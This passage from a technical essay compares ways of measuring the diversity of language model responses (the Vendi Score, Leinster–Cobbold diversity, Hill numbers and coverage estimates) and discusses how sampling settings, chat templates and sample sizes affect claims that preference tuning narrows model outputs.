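Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, use the similarities differently. Let K be the table of similarities between all n responses. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. Each eigenvalue, written λ_i, is roughly the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction. The Vendi Score treats these shares as if they were the proportions of types, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

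VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

If the n responses have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* connects this to Hill numbers of every order. It proves that if responses fall into groups, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares. The ten pet recommendations would give 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The Hill formula can therefore take eigenvalues in place of proportions:

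VS_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The paper tests these scores on collections of coloured shapes. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In a collection with four classes, some of them very rare, the order-1 score was only about 3. Scores with orders below 1 did detect the rare class.

The paper presents this as a failure of the original score, but the Hill number of order 1 behaves the same way. Three types with shares of 33% each and a fourth with 1% give 3.14 at order 1 and 3.79 at order 0.1. Using eigenvalues still requires choosing an order.

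Low orders can also fail to show the loss of a rare type. In simulations of a small molecule, one of its shapes made up about 1% of the samples. Removing that shape changed the score clearly at orders 0.5 and 1, but hardly at all at the lowest and highest orders. The low orders probably failed because they also respond to every small variation within the common shapes. Language model responses nearly always vary in wording, so a low-order Vendi Score might mostly count rewordings. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, but that advice comes from work on image generators.

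### Why the two measures disagree

Suppose a model gives three responses, and each pair has a similarity of 0.9.

| Order | Hill number | Leinster–Cobbold diversity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| infinity | 3 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Suppose a model gives three responses equally often, and each pair has a similarity of 0.9. The Hill number is 3 because it ignores similarity. The Leinster–Cobbold measure uses each response's ordinariness, which is its average similarity to all the responses, including itself. Here that is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.933 for every response, so the diversity is 1/0.933, or about 1.07, whatever the order *q*.

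The eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. At order 0, the Vendi Score counts the eigenvalues above zero (the rank of the matrix), so even a similarity of 0.999 would give a score of 3. At order 2, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of the squared similarities, so a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.81. Squaring never raises a number between 0 and 1, so the order-2 Vendi Score is never below the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold value.

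Friedman and Dieng object that the Leinster–Cobbold measure ignores correlations between features. Suppose one model writes two stories in which a lighthouse keeper finds a lost child and two in which a forest ranger steals a boat. Another model writes four stories, one for each combination of character and plot. A shared character and a shared plot each add 0.5 to the similarity between two stories. Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2 for both models at every order, because every story has an ordinariness of 0.5. The order-1 Vendi Score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second. Most readers would probably find the second model's stories more varied, which is a good reason to prefer the Vendi Score.

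But the Vendi Score works only if the similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities between embeddings always meet this condition, but people's judgements may not. If Luna Mist fully matched both Silvermist and Luna Cascade, but those two did not match each other, one eigenvalue would be negative and would not have the logarithm the score needs. The Leinster–Cobbold formula would still work, giving 1.32 at order 2 for the five names. It also allows the similarity of one answer to another to differ from the similarity in the other direction, which is useful when the first entails the second but not the reverse.

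### How far Olmo's diversity fell

The choice of measure greatly affects real results. Karouzos and colleagues published average distances in meaning and Vendi Scores for the Olmo 3 checkpoints, both calculated from cosine similarities. Their average distance d leaves out comparisons of a response with itself, but the Leinster–Cobbold formula includes them, so with 16 responses per prompt the order-2 diversity is 1/(1 − 15d/16).

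| Comparison | Average distance | Vendi Score, order 1 | Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to finished Think, all tasks | 0.32 to 0.12 (−62%) | 3.4 to 1.8 (−47%) | 1.43 to 1.13 (−21%) |
| Base to finished Think, stories | 0.540 to 0.199 (−63%) | 6.9 to 2.6 (−62%) | 2.03 to 1.23 (−39%) |
| Instruct before and after DPO, TruthfulQA | 0.327 to 0.158 (−52%) | 3.4 to 2.0 (−41%) | 1.44 to 1.17 (−19%) |

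The last column is calculated from published averages, not from individual prompts. Inverting an average similarity gives the harmonic mean of the prompts' effective numbers. Their arithmetic mean would be at least as high and might fall by a different percentage.

The bottom row shows the effect of preference tuning alone. DPO removed about half, two fifths or a fifth of the diversity on TruthfulQA, depending on the measure. All three measures fell, but they share the same embeddings, so their agreement does not independently confirm a loss. Karouzos and colleagues make the same point about their distances and Vendi Scores.

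The measures' results differ partly because an effective number cannot go below 1. Across all tasks, the amount above 1 fell by 70% for the Leinster–Cobbold measure (from 0.43 to 0.13) and by 67% for the Vendi Score (from 2.4 to 0.8), both close to the 62% fall in distance. The measures therefore give roughly similar estimates of how close the finished model came to giving a single answer, but different estimates of how many answers the base model could lose. However, the amount above 1 isn't a good replacement for the effective number because it does not satisfy the replication principle.

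### Three order-2 values for the same websites

A difference in order explains some of the gap between the last two columns, but measures can differ just as much at the same order. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 promotional websites, each for a different business, that graduate students had built with AI tools. They used an image model to convert each homepage into an embedding, and the average similarity across all 2,628 pairs was 0.228.

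All three measures were taken at order 2 from the same embeddings. The Vendi Score was 12.0. The Hill number was 6.0 when the researchers sorted the sites into six clusters and counted nine leftover sites separately. The average similarity implies a Leinster–Cobbold value of about 4.2. The effective number of designs therefore varies nearly threefold depending on the measure.

Boussioux and colleagues prefer the Vendi Score because it does not depend on clustering. That is an advantage, since the number of clusters ranged from 3 to 12 across 60 settings. But the score does depend on the embeddings, which nobody had checked against people's judgements of which sites looked alike.

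Mixing measures can also distort a comparison. The researchers describe the businesses as roughly twice as diverse as their websites, comparing 21.6 effective types of business with the websites' Vendi Score of 12.0. But the 21.6 is an order-2 Hill number over categories, and the matching figure for the websites is 6.0, which would make the businesses 3.6 times as diverse. Neither ratio shows that AI tools made the sites alike, because the study did not include sites built in other ways.

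### A shared topic limits the count

Embeddings reflect the topic that responses to one prompt share, and this limits the effective number. If every pair has a similarity of s, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of n responses is

1/(s + (1−s)/n)

which can never exceed 1/s. In the reanalysis of the Artificial Hivemind responses, answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. At that level, the effective number cannot go above 1.43, even if a model gives a thousand different ideas. The Olmo base model's overall value happens to be 1.43 as well, but the two studies' similarities may not be on the same scale, so this does not mean that all its answers were different.

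For the Vendi Score of order 2, the limit is 1/s², or 2.04 when s is 0.7. The order-1 score has no such limit and rises with the sample size. With s still at 0.7, 16 responses score 3.9 and 100 score 7.2. In practice, the number of dimensions in the embeddings eventually stops the rise, but order-1 scores from samples of different sizes are still not comparable.

Biologists have a similar problem with the parasite *Plasmodium*. Leinster and Cobbold point out that any two strains look almost identical when researchers compare whole genomes. To measure how varied the parasite appears to the immune system, researchers should compare only the relevant region of the genome. For a language model, this might mean extracting the recommended pet or the plot from each response before measuring similarity.

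Another option, suggested by Leinster and Cobbold, is to convert a distance d into a similarity with Z = exp(−ud), where a larger u makes small differences count for more. The table shows the result for the Olmo distances at order 2, assuming for simplicity that every pair of responses is the average distance apart.

| u | Base (d = 0.32) | Finished Think (d = 0.12) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.12 | −17% |
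| 5 | 3.97 | 1.73 | −56% |
| 10 | 9.93 | 2.90 | −71% |
| 100 | 16.00 | 16.00 | none |

At u = 100, even two responses 0.12 apart count as wholly different, so both models appear to give 16 separate answers. Percentage changes in a similarity-based effective number therefore mean little unless the researcher can justify the scale. This weakens one of the main arguments for effective numbers. The replication principle still holds, but only when responses in different groups have a similarity of 0, and answers to one prompt rarely meet that condition.

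Leinster and Cobbold accept that the choice is subjective. They argue that diversity always depends on which characteristics matter, and suggest plotting it against both q and u. That is reasonable for describing a community, but it does not determine whether a model has lost a fifth of its answers or two thirds. Human judgements could help researchers choose u so that pairs people consider the same answer have similarities near 1 and other pairs near 0. But the better this works, the closer the measure comes to counting types, and borderline cases like Luna Mist become a problem again.

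### Testing measures that use embeddings

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 ways of turning embeddings into a diversity score. They built collections of 10,000 items and varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. A good measure should rank five such collections correctly by diversity, giving a correlation of 1.

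On sentences from Wikipedia, the best overall measure was Graph Entropy, which first turns the texts into a network. Its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score of order 1. The average distance between pairs, the most widely used measure, did so much worse that the researchers advise against it.

This also counts against the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold measure. With cosine similarities and a fixed sample size, it rises whenever the average distance rises, so it would rank collections in the same order as the average distance does and get the same correlation. The average distance also changes little once a collection is varied. If the categories are equally frequent and completely dissimilar, going from 10 to 50 of them raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98. Noise can easily hide such a change, and inverting the average afterwards does not remove the noise.

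The benchmark doesn't show that the Olmo distances are wrong. A fall from 0.32 to 0.12 is large, and Karouzos and colleagues measured 16 full responses at a time rather than thousands of single sentences. Su and colleagues tested only whether measures rank collections correctly, so their results don't support any particular percentage change, including changes in the Vendi Score.

No measure responded to only one kind of change, so a lower score could mean that a model produces fewer ideas, repeats one of them more often, or produces ideas that are more alike. Results also varied with the embedding model. Average distance detected evenness poorly with one embedding model and well with another. As the researchers expected, embeddings designed to represent style did not capture differences in topic.

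The reverse problem is more worrying for studies of preference tuning. If embeddings of meaning also reflect some style, a model that learns a uniform, helpful tone could appear to lose ideas. Karouzos and colleagues found that response length did not explain which Olmo models were more diverse, but a uniform tone could still have contributed to the differences.

### A score without embeddings

Khoriaty and colleagues avoid embeddings by using a separate base model's predictions. Their score, Decan, multiplies two quantities. The first is how poorly the model predicts the last response when given the others in a random order, measured in bits per byte. The second is high when each response is plausible by itself, so that random text does not count as diverse.

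On 150 general prompts, OLMo 2's average score was 0.481 bits per byte for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. Bits per byte are not an effective number of answers, so the 13% fall at DPO does not mean the model had 13% fewer answers.

More predictable wording can lower this score substantially. If earlier responses don't make later ones easier to predict, the score is h × 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise of a single response in bits per byte. The score is 0.50 at 1 bit per byte and 0.35 at half a bit. A model that learned to write more predictable sentences could therefore lose nearly a third of its score while its answers remained independent, a drop about as large as the one from the OLMo base model to SFT.

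The researchers also tested Decan on sets of five human-written responses, some varied and some repetitive. Across nine tests, it was 3.7% to 21% less accurate at telling the two kinds of set apart than a measure based on sentence embeddings. Decan's score also depends on which language model processes the texts. Qwen2.5-3B gave a higher score to a set of scrambled texts (0.29) than to a coherent set (0.19), while the older and weaker GPT-2 gave the scrambled set the lower score (0.19, against 0.26 for the coherent set).

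Text usually becomes easier to predict as a response goes on, so the researchers cut the responses to each prompt to the same length. They had to discard 111 of their 300 prompts because the responses were too short. Despite these weaknesses, the method is a useful check on embeddings, since its errors come from a different source. It would be a better check if researchers reported how much the earlier responses reduced the surprise, because that part of the score measures whether the answers are alike.

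## How many responses to sample, and under what settings

Every measure discussed so far uses a sample of responses, and a small sample can hide most of the difference between two models. If a model gives K types equally often, the chance that a particular type is still missing after n draws is (1 − 1/K)^n, a formula that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses to explain why unseen types are easy to overlook. The expected number of types in the sample is therefore

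K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^n]

If a model's responses fall into K equally likely types, 16 draws will contain on average 14.9 distinct types when K is 100 and 15.9 when K is 1,000. A tenfold difference in diversity therefore appears as a 7% difference in the number of types observed.

### The ceiling in Liu's cluster counts

Liu drew ten responses per question, and the base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters, close to the maximum of ten. The last column of the table gives the number of equally common types that would produce each average, calculated with the formula.

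| Model | Mean clusters in ten draws | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 3.58 | 3.7 |
| Zephyr, base | 9.28 | 60 |
| Zephyr, SFT | 8.63 | 30 |
| Zephyr, SFT and DPO | 8.01 | 20 |
| Tulu 3, base | 9.46 | 81 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 9.02 | 43 |
| Tulu 3, SFT, DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 62 |

Qwen's 2.6-fold fall in clusters would correspond to a 15-fold fall in types. In Zephyr, SFT and DPO each lowered the cluster count by about 7%, but by the same conversion SFT removed half the types and DPO a third of the rest. The ceiling lowers the count most for the more varied model, so the measured loss from tuning is often too small.

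Each converted figure is a lower bound on the true average number of types, not a good estimate of it, because unequal shares make repeats more likely. If DPO left Zephyr with a few common answers and hundreds of rare ones, its true richness could be far above 20 and the true loss at order 0 smaller than the measured loss.

The share of questions with a single cluster also depends on how many responses are sampled. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, three responses will all be that answer 73% of the time, but ten will be only 35% of the time. For Qwen's instruct version on the full benchmark, Liu found a single cluster on 46% of questions with three responses and 40% with ten.

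Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of Olmo 3's responses by the average distance between pairs. This average has the same expected value for 16 responses as for 1,600, because it leaves out comparisons of a response with itself. Their Vendi Scores, however, cannot exceed 16, the number of responses in each sample.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Coverage, the total probability of the types already in the sample, shows how serious the problem is. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons (types that occur exactly once) among the n responses. If one response is removed, its type is missing from the other n − 1 only if that type was a singleton. The fraction f₁/n therefore estimates the chance that a new response will belong to an unseen type. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that this chance equals the total probability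 of all unseen types.

In the pet example, with six cats, two goldfish, one hamster and one canary, two of the ten responses are singletons, so the estimated coverage is 80%. The ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost refined the estimate by also using the types that occur exactly twice. If f1 types occur once and f2 occur twice, their formula is

1 − (f1/n) × (n − 1)f1 / [(n − 1)f1 + 2f2]

which gives 82% for the pets.

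Dividing the observed number of types by the coverage gives a rough estimate of the total number. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces this correction to the statisticians Darroch and Ratcliff. With the Good–Turing coverage, the four observed pets give an estimate of five. But the estimate is very unstable when a model's responses are varied. Ten responses with one matching pair contain nine types and give an estimate of 45, while a second matching pair lowers it to 20. If all ten differ, the estimated coverage is 0 and the estimate is undefined.

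Rarefaction compares models without estimating their total number of types. The older method cuts every sample to the same number of responses, while Chao and Jost recommend cutting to the same coverage. Suppose one model gives 10 types equally often and another gives 100. After 16 draws each, their samples contain 8.1 and 14.9 types on average, so the second model looks less than twice as varied as the first. At 80% coverage, the samples contain 8 and 80 types, which matches the true tenfold difference. Reaching that coverage takes about 15 draws from the first model and 160 from the second.

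Rarefaction cannot make two samples comparable if the more varied one is too small. The expected coverage of a single response is the sum of the squared proportions, which is the collision probability. A tuned model with a collision probability of 0.42 therefore reaches 42% coverage on average with its first response. If the base model's whole sample covers only 20%, even cutting the tuned model's sample to one response leaves its expected coverage too high, so the only solution is to draw more responses from the base model.

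### Why low orders need more draws

At order 2, researchers can remove the bias of a small sample by comparing only pairs of different responses, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did. The estimate of the collision probability is then

Σ n_i(n_i − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n_i is the number of responses of type i. For the pets this is 32/90, or 0.356, so the order-2 value rises from 2.38 to 2.81. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026), which applies this estimate to the openings of repeatedly sampled texts, shows that it is unbiased.

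The estimate can still be very imprecise. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, so a model with 100 equally common types produces 1.2 matching pairs on average, and none 28% of the time. When no pairs match, the estimated effective number is infinite, and *Beyond Parallel Blindness* records the number of draws instead, which brings back the ceiling.

It is better to average the collision estimates over many prompts before inverting. Sampling 16 responses to each of 200 prompts gives 24,000 pairs. A model with 100 equally common types per prompt would produce about 240 matches, and a model with 1,000 types about 24. The two models are therefore easy to distinguish at order 2, even though they look almost identical when we count the types in the same 16 draws.

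Order 0 has no equivalent remedy, because it gives full weight to types that a sample is likely to miss. Suppose the pet model could also give a million other answers, all equally rare and together making up 0.1% of its responses. A sample of 100 responses would miss all of them 90% of the time. These rare answers would raise richness from 4 to 1,000,004, but the order-1 value by only about 2% and the order-2 value by 0.2%. Extrapolation helps only a little. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, a standard estimator of how many new types further draws would find can become unstable once the extra draws outnumber the original sample.

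### What ten responses can support

Many studies of language models draw about ten responses per prompt. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well ten responses can estimate semantic entropy, the logarithm of the order-1 Hill number over clusters of meaning. They wanted to detect wrong answers, which tend to vary more, but measuring diversity involves the same estimation problem. They used an estimate from 100 responses, weighted by the model's own probabilities, in place of the true value.

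The usual formula, which treats the sample proportions as the true ones, gave entropies that were too low on average. McCabe and colleagues corrected it with an estimate of the total number of semantic clusters. They took this estimate from the Good–Turing correction, unless all ten responses differed or a second estimate, based on how strongly the responses entailed one another, was larger. In those cases they used the second estimate. The corrected entropies were more accurate for all five models on all four sets of questions.

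The remaining errors were large. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error for Gemma 2 9B fell from 1.64 to 0.78. If the entropies are in nats, the typical error in the effective number fell from a factor of about 3.6 to about 2.4. All five models were instruct models, and a base model with more varied answers would probably be harder to measure. The correction is worth making, but ten responses to one prompt are too few to measure a modest change from preference tuning.

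### Exact distributions for short answers

Researchers don't need to sample responses if a prompt has only a few short answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer, calculated the probability of each possible answer from the token probabilities, and compared 15 pairs of base and instruct models. For integers from 1 to 30, Ansari reports how far each distribution's entropy falls below the maximum. The order-1 Hill number is 30 × e^(−d), where d is this shortfall.

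| Model line | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 |

Diversity fell in all 15 pairs of base and instruct models. Small samples cannot explain these losses, and no ceiling distorts them. The models were asked for random integers, for which 30 equally common answers would be ideal. But comparing base and instruct models does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, and a result for random integers may not apply to stories or advice.

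### The largest study to use a Hill number

Wright and colleagues' study of 27 models and 155 topics is the fullest direct use of a Hill number on language model output. Llama 3.1 70B split the models' 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. A classifier compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones, and the researchers counted claims that entailed each other as one type. For each topic, they reduced each model's set of claims to match the lowest coverage that any model had reached, then calculated the Hill number of order 1.

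Diversity rose from one generation to the next in most model families, with Qwen the exception. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110. The true gap is probably wider, because the search results usually had lower coverage than the models' claims. Larger models were less diverse. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims, small ones about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Giving the models retrieved web pages added about 657 effective claims.

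The coverage estimates depend on how claims are grouped. A judge model checked some of the ungrouped claims and assigned about 14% of them to an existing type. Claims wrongly left ungrouped create false singletons, which make coverage look lower than it is.

All 27 models were finished assistants, and the newer ones also differ from the older ones in their pretraining data and many other ways, so we can't infer from the rise in diversity whether post-training narrows models.

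Wright and colleagues used 200 prompt templates for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Multiplying 27 models by 155 topics, 200 templates and two settings (with and without web pages) gives 1.67 million, so each model seems to have answered each prompt only once. The study therefore measures the range of claims people would see if they asked about a topic in many ways. That range matters for public knowledge, but it is different from the variety of answers to one request.

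### Temperature and top-p

Sampling settings change the distribution that a study measures. A temperature of T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For one-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the shares before rescaling. In the earlier example of four equally useful answers, typicality bias had the same effect when α equalled β, lowering the order-2 value from 3.33 to 2.54. Sampling a base model at a temperature of 1 and a tuned model at 0.5 could therefore produce the same drop even if tuning had changed nothing.

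Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then deletes the rest. With p at 0.9, it would delete the rarest of the four answers, which lowers richness from 4 to 3 and the order-2 value from 3.33 to 2.79. Drawing more responses cannot recover a deleted answer. The loss does not show up in coverage estimates either, because they describe only the distribution that remains. Wright and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so some rare claims may have had no chance of appearing in their samples.

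The effect of top-p varies greatly with the other settings. In most of Ansari's tests it was small compared with the effect of tuning. But when Qwen3-0.6B chose from 30 integers at a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 left only 5 possible answers on one computer and 11 on another. The computers used different number formats, and tiny rounding differences changed which integers top-p excluded. At a temperature of 1, both computers kept 21.

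Liu tested several settings on the instruct version of Qwen3-14B. The average number of clusters fell from 3.58 to 3.40 with a top-p of 0.9, and to 2.96 with a temperature of 0.7. Both changes concentrate the distribution, so they were unlikely to undo the narrowing and are weak evidence for Liu's conclusion that changing the settings cannot undo it. In a smaller test with five responses per question, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of questions whose responses all fell into one cluster from 62% to 38%.

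The same setting can also affect training stages differently. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that top-p had no discernible effect on story diversity, while temperature had a notable effect only on OLMo's SFT model. The measured difference between an SFT checkpoint and a later one may therefore depend on the sampling temperature.

Raising the temperature until a tuned model matches its predecessor's diversity would not be a fair test by itself, since high temperatures also produce nonsense. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), no model gave more than 30% valid outputs at a temperature of 3. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that flattening the distribution gives more probability to rare valid tokens but also to very many invalid ones. They measure diversity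 as the order-1 Hill number of the valid answers divided by the number of valid answers that exist, and plot it against the share of responses that are valid. They warn that comparing sampling methods at one temperature can mislead. Comparing checkpoints at one temperature can mislead too, so it would help to plot this curve for each checkpoint.

### The format of the prompt and the answer

Assistants normally receive a request inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five finetuned models the same requests with and without their templates. Across nine tasks, diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story completions, removing the template doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses, from 0.19 to 0.38. Raising the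 temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it.

The entropy of the same model's book recommendations rose from 1.49 to 4.03 without the template. The effective number of books therefore rose from 4.4 to 56 if these figures are in nats, or from 2.8 to 16 if they are in bits. Training cannot explain the difference, because the weights were identical. Some of the extra variety may have come from poorer answers, since a reward model gave higher scores to responses written with the template in a related test.

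This complicates comparisons between base models and assistants, because base models usually have no chat template. An SFT checkpoint and its preference-tuned successor can normally use the same template. Even small additions to the template can change the results. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer:", Qwen3-1.7B's most common integer changed from 12 to 15, and its order-1 value fell from about 1.7 to 1.05.

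The requested output format can matter too. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the 31 prompts of *The One-Word Census* but asked for the answers in JSON. When 44 models each answered "Pick a word" four times, the number of distinct words, which is the pooled Hill number of order 0, fell by 31%, from 52 to 36. The most common word, "serendipity", rose from 41% of answers to 64%, so the pooled Hill number of order infinity fell by 36%, from 2.4 to 1.6.

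Most of this narrowing was between models. Within a model, the ratio of distinct answers to samples, averaged across all prompts, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. Models mainly shifted towards answers that were already common among other models, although the most common answers of some models were new. For example, when asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did in JSON.

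Parikh also tested other formats across all 31 prompts. XML reduced the variety of answers about as much as JSON did, the less common formats YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and plain square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that most of the effect comes from training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON and XML. The results fit that explanation, but the study compared only finished models and used one wording for each format. Forcing valid JSON during sampling, where the provider allowed it, added almost nothing to the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt.

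### A before-and-after test

A direct test of preference tuning should start by comparing an SFT checkpoint with the checkpoint that DPO or RLHF produced from it, with no RLVR in between. The test needs several model lines because Zephyr and Tulu 3 gave such different results. A useful control would be a copy of the SFT checkpoint given further SFT on only the preferred responses. If its diversity fell as much as the preference-tuned model's, the cause would probably be the content of the preferred responses rather than the preference objective.

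Both checkpoints need the same prompts, chat template, output format, length limit and number format. The main comparison should use a temperature of 1 without top-p, because this samples from the distribution that training changed. Researchers could then repeat it with a typical product's settings and at several temperatures, reporting the share of valid answers at each temperature.

The number of responses to sample should depend on coverage, the share of the probability that belongs to types already seen. Reaching 90% coverage takes about 22 draws if there are 10 equally common types and about 230 if there are 100. A pilot of 50 responses per prompt would show which prompts need more. For stories, where almost every response may be new, 90% coverage could be impractical, and it would be better to estimate the Hill number of order 2 from pairs of responses and make no claim about richness,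 the total number of types.

The same classifier should group both checkpoints' responses, in mixed order and without labels showing which model wrote them. For each prompt, researchers can divide the Hill number after tuning by the one before and take the logarithm, then average the logarithms across prompts. At order 2, where some prompts may have no matching pairs, they should average the collision probabilities across prompts for each checkpoint, then take the ratio.

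The confidence interval should come from resampling prompts, because even thousands of extra responses to one prompt don't show how tuning affects others. Suppose the log ratio of diversity after tuning to diversity before averages −0.20 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.10, a loss of between 10% and 26%. With only 10 prompts and the same spread, the interval would run from a loss of more than 40% to a gain of more than 10%, regardless of the number of responses per prompt.
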